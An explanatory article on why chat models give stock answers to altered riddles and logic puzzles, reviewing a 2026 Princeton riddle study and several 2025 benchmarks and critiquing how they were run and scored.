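# Commonsense failures of chat models on altered riddles and trick questions

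## What an altered riddle tests, and how chat models are trained

Large language models are programs that write text piece by piece. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The best of them reach gold-medal level in programming contests, but they also get some questions wrong that most adults find easy. One well-documented group of these errors involves altered puzzles, which are well-known riddles or problems that someone has changed by a few words so that the usual answer is wrong. The stock answer is the usual published answer to the original puzzle, and a model makes a recall error when it gives the stock answer to an altered puzzle.

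The wolf, goat and cabbage problem, which goes back at least to the ninth century, shows how this works. A farmer has to get all three over a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The stock answer takes seven crossings. He rows the goat over, comes back alone, rows the wolf over, brings the goat back, rows the cabbage over, comes back alone and fetches the goat. People miss the step where he brings the goat back.

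An altered version leaves out the wolf and the cabbage and gives the farmer a boat with room for himself and the goat. They can cross together in one trip, and there is no risk of anything being eaten.

The economist Gary Smith reported several chatbots' answers to a puzzle of this kind in *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (Mind Matters, 2024). The puzzle came from Abhijit Mahabal, an engineer at Pinterest. ChatGPT's answer to Mahabal had the man and the goat cross while leaving the boat behind, and ended with the man ferrying a cabbage that wasn't in the puzzle. Smith then tried other chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot had the man walk back across the river. Google's Gemini gave a four-trip plan and wrote that the goat was never alone, although the plan leaves it alone after the first trip.

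At best, these answers contain parts of the seven-crossing solution. *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of altered puzzles by the pseudonymous developer cpldcpu (2024), includes a slightly different version that keeps the wolf, the cabbage and the one-item boat but asks only how to get the goat across. The farmer can row the goat over and stop there, because a wolf won't eat a cabbage. According to cpldcpu's note, every model tried on this version gave the full, complicated solution to the original problem.

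Those models date from 2024 or before, so the transcripts are out of date. By January 2025 cpldcpu was reporting steady improvement, especially since OpenAI's o1. The general problem persists in newer models, though. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and an altered version of each. Without writing out any reasoning first, the models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones.

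Altering a puzzle is meant to expose a gap like that. A model can get the original right by working it out or by remembering the answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which. On the altered version, the two methods give different answers. cpldcpu compares the error to the Einstellung effect in people, the habit of applying a practised method to a problem it no longer fits.

### How developers train a chat model

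A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any tuning as an assistant. Developers give it a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. If hundreds of websites repeat a riddle word for word, the model can train on it hundreds of times. Finished chat models still retain some of this wording. When Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest verbatim, the models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word.

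Preference tuning usually comes after some training on sample conversations. The model writes several answers to the same request, human or AI raters pick the ones they prefer, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Much of what makes a text predictor behave like an assistant comes from this tuning. Raters may not prefer the answer based on the most literal reading of the question.

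Reasoning training is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems whose final answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes a long chain of reasoning and then an answer. Training makes the whole chain more probable if the answer is correct and less probable if it is wrong. In the basic method, the individual steps are not graded. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of models trained this way.

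Thinking mode is a setting that the user or developer can often change from one question to the next. When it is on, the model writes out reasoning before it answers; otherwise it answers straight away. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, as one that offers both options. A report that Qwen3 failed a puzzle is therefore incomplete unless it states the setting. Labels in this literature can also mislead, as when Jang and colleagues apply "base" to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned as an assistant.

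### Recall, relations and physical situations

A model can make a recall error only when the altered riddle has a famous original. If nobody had ever written about the wolf and the cabbage, a model couldn't answer the goat question with an older solution.

Chat models also make mistakes on simple questions about how people or things are related. Suppose a girl has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? The answer is three, because the girl is also their sister, and a model that answers two has left her out. Models can make this mistake even when the question isn't based on a famous riddle, so memory of a stock answer seems a poor explanation for it.

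Errors about physical situations tend to involve an unstated constraint, a condition that the question's goal requires but that the questioner thought too obvious to mention. For example, some models have advised walking to a nearby car wash, missing that the car has to be there to be washed.

Some errors fit more than one category. One item in cpldcpu's collection offers thirteen coins, one of them fake, and a digital scale. The well-known coin puzzles use a balance, which only compares one side with the other, whereas a digital scale gives a weight. cpldcpu reports that all models produced confused instructions for a balance. This is both a recall error and a physical error, and it matters little which category it is put in.

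### Three readings of a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the standard seven-crossing solution to an altered river puzzle. It may have retrieved that solution because the question's wording closely resembles the original. It may have treated the question as a mistyped version of the original and solved the puzzle the user presumably meant. Or the question may have been ambiguous, and the answer was reasonable under one reading.

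How serious the failure is depends on which of these happened. Retrieval means the details of the question had too little influence on the answer. Repairing a typo is useful in most conversations, but a fault when the user meant what they wrote. If the question was ambiguous, whoever wrote it is to blame.

Changing a puzzle's story but keeping its logic helps to test whether a model is retrieving a remembered answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, used an altered puzzle about 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and both turn maroon. (The original has 13 purple chameleons, and there the answer is no.) A rewritten twin replaces the chameleons with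 fans of three football clubs and keeps the logic. A model that solves the twin but fails the chameleon version can do the reasoning, so the familiar wording must be causing the failure. On a set of 64 such pairs, every model they tested did better on the twins. However, during the automatic rewriting they rejected any twin that the model doing the rewriting could not then solve, which biases the set towards easier twins.

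The twin also does not rule out that the model is correcting a presumed typo. A question about football fans resembles no famous puzzle, so it offers nothing to correct, and a model that silently repairs typos would pass it too. Telling the model that the wording is intended helps separate retrieval from repair. If the model was only repairing a presumed typo, the stock answer should disappear. If the stock answer persists, retrieval looks more likely.

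Real outputs are not always this easy to classify. In an example from Jang and colleagues, a puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic task of moving discs between pegs). In its written reasoning, the model dismissed the statement as a typo and went on to the Tower of Hanoi solution. Jang and colleagues call this pattern "Input Distrust". A puzzle in Malek and colleagues' set has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. OpenAI's o1 answered three, the stock answer to a riddle that has only ducks in it, and explained that "the chicken" was one of the three ducks, nicknamed Chicken. The altered word affected the explanation but not the answer. Even this is imperfect evidence about the cause, because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer.

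The natural way to check whether an item is ambiguous is to ask other people. If careful readers split between two answers, or accept both once they hear the case for each, then a model's "error" on that item is little evidence of a commonsense failure. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but while marking they found that some altered riddles also had a valid inventive answer, and they decided to accept those as well. Their main finding held under both marking schemes. Jang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by adding instructions, such as a request for the simplest valid solution.

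The river puzzles also have flaws. Mahabal never says that the boat holds both passengers, and a reader of cpldcpu's version could fairly wonder why the wolf and the cabbage are there if only the goat has to cross. That reader could conclude that the asker probably wanted everything moved, so seven crossings is a defensible answer. But Mahabal's question doesn't mention a cabbage, so its ambiguity doesn't excuse an answer that includes one.

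### From screenshots to collections

Many early examples circulated as screenshots. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes several from X. In one puzzle, a farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for one person and two animals, and models sometimes proposed five crossings when one was enough. In another, GPT-4o was told that the farmer didn't need to cross, but it still planned nine crossings. International Policy Digest reported that ChatGPT, given a toothless wolf, a dead goat and a plastic cabbage, still warned against leaving them alone together. FavTutor, a tutoring site and not a strong source, credits the chicken puzzle to the mathematician Timothy Gowers and says the latest ChatGPT model at the time got it right.

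A single screenshot shows that a model gave an answer once. Chat models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a right answer and a wrong one within a minute. People also tend to post the failures. If a model errs once in fifty attempts and five thousand people try the question, about a hundred of them will see an error they can post. The model version also matters but is often missing, and the thinking setting is just as easy to leave out. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who passed Mahabal's example on to Smith, did not know which version of ChatGPT had produced it.

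Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared standard test questions, including some from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, with reworded versions. Of the questions the median model failed in the standard wording, it answered 64% correctly under at least one rewording, and of those it passed, it answered 18% incorrectly under at least one. The "at least one" standard is easy to meet when there are several rewordings. By a stricter count in the same paper, 28% of the failures became successes under most of the rewordings.

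Because of this randomness, researchers usually ask each question several times and report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. Fascendini and colleagues gave each of their 60 items to each of nine models ten times, in a fresh call each time, for 5,400 responses. A model that gets an item right seven times in ten has a pass@1 of 0.7 on that item, and its score is the average over all items. Pass@1 estimates how often someone who asks once gets a right answer, but it is less informative about dependability. At 0.7, four independent attempts all succeed only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, therefore also uses pass^k, which requires success on every attempt.

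Collections of puzzles began to replace individual screenshots in May 2024. cpldcpu opened *Misguided Attention* on May 20, and Williams and Huckle (2024) released a benchmark of 30 questions in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* on May 30. Santilli soon objected, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, that many of the questions were subjective and had several valid answers, such as one about the best way to race six horses to find the fastest.

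Version 0.3 of *Misguided Attention*, from January 2025, holds about fifty prompts, many of them suggested by users. Some alterations remove the difficulty, as when a runaway trolley heads towards five people who are already dead. Others reverse the goal. In one game show, two doors hide cars and the third hides a donkey, and cpldcpu notes that most models give a strategy for winning the donkey. Other alterations make the task impossible. One prompt asks for four litres to be measured with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, but filling and emptying them only gives multiples of six. According to cpldcpu, most models list pouring steps anyway, without checking whether they could work.

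The collection is uneven as evidence. Its notes describe "most" or "all" models as failing a prompt, usually without naming the models or counting the attempts. Several riddles are listed without an intended answer, only a remark about what the answer is not. cpldcpu has since set up a scored evaluation on a subset of the prompts to track how newer models do.

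## Riddles with the trick taken out: the Princeton experiment

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. Fascendini and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton University, used this pair to introduce their study in June 2026. They call the Monday version a "riddle riddle". It looks like a riddle but can be answered by reading it literally.

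The Princeton experiment tested whether a model looks for a trick because the question needs one or because the question looks like a riddle. A model that looks for a trick in anything resembling a riddle should do well on the originals and badly on the altered versions.

### Thirty pairs, nine models and a hundred people

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles online and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied, keeping the structure and approximate length. In the actual test set, the cowboy rides in on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so four people went fishing. About a third of the riddles are descriptions that end in "What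 am I?" or something similar. One describes a map as having cities but no houses and forests but no trees. The altered version has cities, houses, forests and trees, and its answer is the Earth, although the answer key also accepts any country.

The nine models were GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and the freely downloadable DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 397B. Each model answered every item ten times. The prompt called the items "word problems" and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. It contained no examples and no hint about tricks.

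The same items went to 100 adults from Princeton's participant pool, who took part in a quiet room on campus for course credit or $10. Each person answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, in random order, with a brief explanation and no time limit. About ten people answered each item.

### How the researchers scored the answers

Fascendini and colleagues coded every answer for accuracy and kind of reasoning. Reasoning was inventive if it relied on a trick, such as a pun or an unusual reading of a word, and literal if it took the question at face value. They left out blank answers, answers whose reasoning they couldn't classify, and eight human answers from people who already knew the riddle.

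Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the models' answers, and a person independently coded 240 of them as a check. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was at least 0.90 for accuracy and at least 0.81 for reasoning. Claude wasn't blind, because its instructions specified which version of the riddle it was marking and that the trick no longer applied in the altered one. Two people coded all the human answers and settled their disagreements by discussion.

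Fascendini and colleagues call their original marking, which accepted only one answer, strict scoring, and their later, more generous marking permissive scoring. Permissive scoring accepts the explanations that the cowboy who leaves on Sunday arrived at midnight and left the same morning, and that the cowboy who leaves on Monday arrived on a horse called Sunday. They treat the permissive scores as their main results.

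The answer key has some flaws, though they are small next to the differences the study found. On an altered item about when Christmas ends, only December 25 counts as correct, although many churchgoers would say early January. For five of the 30 genuine riddles, the researchers class the stock answer as literal, such as "a kitten" for what looks and acts like a cat but isn't a cat. So only 25 of the pairs contrast an inventive answer with a literal one.

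### Models and people did badly on opposite versions

People got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right, while the models got 84.9% and 50.7%. Over both kinds together, the models got 67.9% right and people got 65.8%, so a single combined score would have made them look about the same.

| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Inventive reasoning on altered riddles | Genuine riddles reproduced almost word for word |
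|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 37.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 68.4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 63.7% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 77.8% | 43% |

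The accuracy and reasoning columns are regression estimates for a riddle of average difficulty, and the accuracies are slightly more extreme than the raw percentages. In the raw data, Opus 4.6 got 97.7% of its attempts at genuine riddles right and 34.6% of those at altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.0% and 86.0%.

Opus and Gemini perform almost identically on the genuine riddles, but Gemini ranks first and Opus last on the altered ones. With 30 items, that difference is too large to be noise. The 95% confidence interval is 19.5% to 43.3% for Opus and 84.8% to 94.9% for Gemini. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, got about twice as many altered riddles right as Opus did. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

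When a model got an altered riddle wrong, it had used inventive reasoning 90.8% of the time. This figure only roughly measures recall errors, because the code covers any answer in which the model looked for a trick, whether it gave the stock answer or made up a trick on the spot.

The models responded somewhat to the alterations. They used inventive reasoning on 82.7% of attempts at genuine riddles, which is about what a perfect solver would do, since 25 of the 30 stock answers are inventive. The share dropped to 49.7% on the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues write in a heading that models respond to how problems look and not to what they require, which is too strong for the average model and wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

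People's inventive reasoning dropped much further, from 63.3% to 11.6%. Their trouble was with the genuine riddles, where 57.6% of their errors came from reading the question literally. In many of the other errors, they seem to have known there was a trick but failed to find one that worked.

### How good the human comparison is

Students and others who sign up for experiments at Princeton are not a cross-section of the public, so their 50.5% on genuine riddles needs checking against other groups. In *Decoding Stumpers*, Goldstein, Havin and colleagues (2023) gave 81 people recruited online one trick riddle each, from a set of 76. They solved 38%, close to the 35% that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had found with the same set. Under strict scoring, the Princeton participants got about the same result, 36.7%, though on different riddles.

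People's scores rise from 36.7% to 50.5% under permissive scoring because some of them found a valid answer other than the stock one. One would expect this if they were working the riddles out rather than remembering them.

The comparison on the altered riddles is flawed because each person saw six items, half of them without a trick, while the models saw every item in a fresh call. Someone who had just read about three girls keeping dry in the rain with three umbrellas would have learned that some of the questions were plain, but earlier items couldn't influence the models' answers. The mixture could also have made people more suspicious of the plain questions, so it isn't clear how much it helped them. Using only each person's first item would remove the difference but discard five-sixths of the data.

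People could also take as long as they liked. Most of the models had to answer straight away.

### Testing memory for the original riddles

The low scores on altered riddles suggest that models were remembering the originals. Fascendini and colleagues tested this more directly by having models complete each original riddle from its first 40%. For the cowboy riddle, that opening is "A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, he". They chose 40% after piloting other lengths. The first 20% often doesn't identify the riddle, while the first 60% leaves mostly "How is that possible?", which a model can guess without having seen the riddle.

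They then compared the continuation with the real text using a score called ROUGE-L. The score is twice the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose a model writes that the cowboy stays "for three days" where the original has "one night", and gets everything else right. The continuation has 13 words, the original has 12, and ten words match, so the score is 20/25, or 0.8. Fascendini and colleagues count 0.8 or above as near-verbatim, so this continuation just qualifies.

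Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 riddles to that standard, and Qwen3.5 reproduced one. All nine models could complete the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo). No model could complete certain other riddles.

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. The rank correlation across the nine models was 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is weak evidence about the role of memory, because a stronger model could be better at both.

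A second analysis avoids this problem by looking at individual riddles. It tests whether a given model does better on riddles whose wording is familiar to it, after adjusting for each model's overall accuracy and each riddle's difficulty. The results are odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4.

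If a model's ROUGE-L score on a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, which would raise an 80% chance to about 85%. But its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

This is the best evidence in the paper that memory of the original causes some of the errors. If better recall were just a sign of a better model, models with better recall should be more accurate on both versions. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. The models solved 57.8% of the riddles in their original wording and 43.4% after the researchers changed the names and phrasing while trying to keep the trick. The researchers didn't test the new wordings on people, so some may have been harder.

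The effect in the Princeton data is modest, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.10 to 1.84 for the genuine riddles and 0.64 to 0.90 for the altered ones. The real intervals are probably wider. Ten attempts by the same model at the same riddle tend to resemble each other, and the regression, which adjusts only for model and riddle, does not fully account for this similarity.

Word-for-word memory can't account for all of the errors either. Llama reproduced only three riddles and Qwen one, yet each got about half of its attempts at the altered riddles wrong. The models may have memorized the answers without the exact wording, and Qwen did paraphrase many of the riddles closely. Or they may have learned to give trick answers to anything that resembles a riddle. Counting the stock answers among the errors would help to decide between these explanations, because the first predicts stock answers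 while the second also allows for new tricks.

Among eight of the nine models, those that reproduced more of the original riddles generally did worse on the altered ones. Opus reproduced the most and did worst, while the three that reproduced the fewest (Haiku, Llama and Qwen) did best. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced as many riddles as Opus but still answered nearly all of the altered ones correctly.

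### The Gemini models were probably thinking

Fascendini and colleagues write that none of the nine models had thinking mode on. They describe turning it off only for Qwen3.5, whose reasoning kept running past the hosting service's time limit. They left the other models on their default settings, which differ from model to model.

According to Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking*, thinking cannot be turned off for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it runs at the "high" level unless the developer picks a lower one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also always thinks, and by default it adjusts the amount to the request. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists the same "high" default for 3.1 Pro. That guide seems to be older, since it still describes Gemini 3 Flash as the latest model in the series, so the default is unlikely to have changed recently.

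If the documentation is right, both Gemini models reasoned before they answered, and the paper's description of them is wrong. The mistake would be easy to make, because the reply doesn't show any reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary.

The description appears to be right for the other models. OpenAI's page on its model, *GPT-5.4*, lists the default reasoning effort as "none". DeepSeek V3.1 thinks only if the request turns thinking on, according to *How do I make the DeepSeek V3.1 model "think"?* (2025), a help page from Together AI, which hosted the model for the main experiment. The evidence for Claude is indirect. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview as the model that thinks when the developer leaves the setting blank, which implies that Opus 4.6 doesn't.

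So Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably differed because Opus answered at once and Gemini reasoned first. The difference is poor evidence that Google has trained a model that is better at noticing when a riddle's trick has been removed.

Thinking can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had it too and got fewer than half of the altered riddles right. It may have used very few thinking tokens if it processed a short riddle as an easy request. Google's interface reports the number of thinking tokens in each reply, so anyone repeating the experiment could check. Running Opus 4.6 on the same 60 items with thinking on and off would be a more informative test. Other researchers have made similar comparisons on other puzzles.

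The main finding doesn't depend on the Gemini models. The raw averages for the other seven are 81.8% on the genuine riddles and 46.0% on the altered ones. But the finding is about models that answer without reasoning first, under a prompt that gives them little room to reason in the answer itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises developers who leave the reasoning effort at "none" to encourage the model to outline its steps before it answers. Fascendini and colleagues instead asked for the answer and then one sentence of explanation, which came too late to improve the answer.

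The no-thinking setting is also becoming less relevant, at least for Claude. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request to disable thinking on that model returns an error, so the 30.1% for Opus 4.6 can't simply be applied to Opus 5.5.

### Whether the questions invite a trick

Nine of the 30 altered items ask how something is possible. That wording implies that something needs explaining, and a cooperative reader will look for it. People don't normally ask how a man who arrived on Sunday and stayed one night could have left on Monday. The "What am I?" items have a similar problem, because people rarely list a tree's branches, fruit, trunk and leaves and then ask what it is.

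This objection is less serious because people read the same questions and gave inventive answers to only about one altered riddle in nine. The mixed set helped them, but it's hard to believe that this accounts for a difference of nearly 40 percentage points. The prompt for the models also didn't call the items riddles.

Some altered riddles have good inventive answers. One is about something that belongs to you and that no one else uses. The intended answer is an everyday object such as a toothbrush, but your voice also counts as correct under the permissive key, which lists an inventive alternative for four of the altered riddles. By the paper's averages, about 5 in every 100 attempts at an altered riddle were inventive and accepted, while about 45 were inventive and wrong.

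Many of the stock answers don't fit the altered text. In one riddle, you must choose between a room on fire, a room with an assassin and a room with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The stock answer is the lion, because it would have starved to death. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion hasn't eaten in three days, so choosing the lion is dangerous.

Fascendini and colleagues consider another defence of the models, that expecting a trick is statistically reasonable because nearly every question of this form in the training data had one. They reply that it doesn't matter whether this is called pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the model isn't checking whether this particular question needs a trick.

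That reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out that a model was correcting a presumed typo, since the prompt never stated that the wording was deliberate. This explanation is quite plausible for the cowboy riddle, where only one word is different, but much less so for the riddle about a doll, who has hands but does not hold and teeth but does not bite. The altered version reverses every clause: the hands hold, the teeth bite, the feet are warm and the eyes see. If the models fail as often on heavily rewritten riddles as on those with one-word changes, typo correction can't be the main cause.

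Fascendini and colleagues also cite a similar result with pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The psychologist Tomer Ullman gave models that can read images a version in which the lines really were unequal, and the models still reported an illusion. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the 30 items caused the riddle result, although Ullman's models were from 2024.

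The researchers say they don't know which features of a riddle make a model look for a trick. They plan to ask models to write altered riddles, reasoning that a model that understands how an altered riddle differs from the original should be able to write one. They also leave open whether training on pairs of original and altered riddles would help, and whether models make the same mistake on problems that aren't riddles.

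## Famous logic puzzles made trivial

The Princeton researchers left open whether models make the same mistake on problems that aren't riddles. Three studies from 2025, which altered well-known logic puzzles or school problems, had already found that they did, at least among that year's models. Malek and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call their altered puzzles "unpuzzles". *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test developed at the technology company ByteDance. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third set, built at Arizona State University.

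### How the researchers altered the puzzles

Malek and colleagues took 97 puzzles from Wikipedia and popular puzzle websites and edited each by hand until the answer was obvious. One original puzzle starts with 100 closed lockers. The first person opens all of them, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if closed and closing it if open), and so on through the hundredth person. The ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares end up open. The altered version stops after the second person, so 50 lockers are open. According to a note in the paper, Gemini answered ten to both versions.

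The people editing the puzzles were instructed to check that large models still used the original solution or gave its answer, and to try again if the models didn't. The set therefore consists largely of alterations that had already fooled a model, so scores on it don't estimate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

For RoR-Bench, 17 native Chinese speakers collected simple problems from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle collections, then changed a condition in each. The altered problem had to require a different method, not just different numbers, while having only one reasonable answer and reading almost the same as the original. At least one of six moderators checked each pair. The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems, about half of them mathematical, and 57 pairs about pictures. Of the altered text problems, 32 have no solution, such as one that asks which way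 the smoke from an electric train blows.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made 149 variants of only 25 originals, about six for each. They say the variants keep the original's reasoning structure and change its answer, but also that they tried to make the puzzles as trivial as possible. These aims are different, and the set seems to contain variants of both kinds. A few of the originals are riddles that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers edited, so a model could hardly have memorized published answers to them.

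### Accuracy before and after the change

All ten models in Malek and colleagues' main test did worse on the altered puzzles. On average, they solved 79.8% of the originals and 44.2% of the altered versions. Yan and colleagues ran 23 models on the text problems, testing two of them both with and without thinking mode, and asked each question five times. The average score was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested six commercial models and five smaller open ones. They describe accuracy on the originals as near-perfect, but accuracy on the variants ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 59.7% for OpenAI's o3.

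Several models appear in more than one study, although not always in exactly the same version:

| Model | Malek and colleagues: original, altered | Yan and colleagues: original, altered | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues: altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3%, 19.6% | 72.9%, 21.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9%, 27.8% | 69.8%, 22.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4%, 38.1% | 73.7%, 21.4% | not tested |
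| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 77.3%, 48.5% | 77.3%, 26.8% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6%, 59.8% | 86.5%, 22.7% | not tested |
| o1 | 86.7%, 59.8% | 86.1%, 29.9% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8%, 62.9% | not tested | 58.4% |
| o3 | 87.6%, 74.2% | not tested | 59.7% |

On RoR-Bench, the drops for reasoning models are 56 points for o1 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1. Bad luck on individual attempts doesn't explain them. Yan and colleagues also report pass@5, which counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct. o1 solved 43% of the altered problems by this measure, so it failed all five attempts on the other 57%.

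Results differ on whether reasoning before answering helps. Malek and colleagues found that o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than GPT-4o on the altered puzzles. On RoR-Bench, o1 scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason first, and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than GPT-4.5. Turning on thinking mode changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 26.8% to 25.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 21.4% to 23.8%. These last two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better because the model stays the same.

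Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report that thinking raises scores by 30 points for OpenAI's models, 10 for Google's and 8 for Anthropic's. But their scores for "thinking" and "non-thinking" ChatGPT are identical to those of o3 and GPT-4o, and the Gemini and Claude scores also match pairs of different models. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so thinking may not be the only reason for its higher score.

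All of these models are old by now. The newest of them, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out in the spring of 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. In Malek and colleagues' results, o3 already had the smallest drop, at 13 points. (The text of their paper says 9.1, but its table gives 87.6% and 74.2%.)

### Where the wrong answers leave the text

A RoR-Bench problem about a boat shows how small the change can be. The boat travels at 15 km/h in still water and takes 8 hours to sail downstream from A to B on a 3 km/h current. The task is to find how long the return trip takes. The boat travels downstream at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, so the distance is 144 km. It returns against the current at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours.

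In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B. The current alone carries it 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return trip under power takes 2 hours. Yan and colleagues print o1's answer to an English translation, which calculates a downstream speed of 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, a distance of 144 km and a return time of 12 hours. The first step wrongly adds the engine's speed to the current's, and the remaining steps follow the correct solution to the original puzzle.

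The translation partly explains the mistake. English speakers told the researchers that "drifting" doesn't clearly rule out using the engine, whereas the Chinese verb does. But o1 made the same mistake when the researchers wrote "floating", and its answer reflected the change only when they used both words together.

In a well-known probability puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. What is the chance that two of them collide? The ants avoid each other only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which are two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they follow each other round and the answer is 0.

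GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One answer has each ant flip a coin, which ignores the word "clockwise" in the question. Another explicitly treats "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". This looks like correcting a typo, which is hard to call unreasonable, since nobody can pick at random from one option.

The same objection doesn't apply to Malek and colleagues' version of the Linda problem, a question by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and readers must decide whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The stock answer is the first, because two things can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. Malek and colleagues add to the description that Linda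 is active in the feminist movement and change the options to being a bank teller or being active in the feminist movement, so the description already states that the second is true.

o1 chose the bank teller. Its answer lists the options of "the classic form", including the old combined option, and proves that this one can't be the more probable. The proof is valid, but it is about an option that isn't in the question.

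### Right answers can be borrowed too

The chameleon puzzle from the same set shows that a model can also reach a correct final answer by reusing the original puzzle's solution. The original starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and the question is whether they can all become the same colour. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, so two counts fall by one and the third rises by two. Divided by 3, the starting counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as subtracting one, so every meeting lowers all three remainders by one (with 0 becoming 2), and they always stay different. If every chameleon had the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder, so this can never happen.

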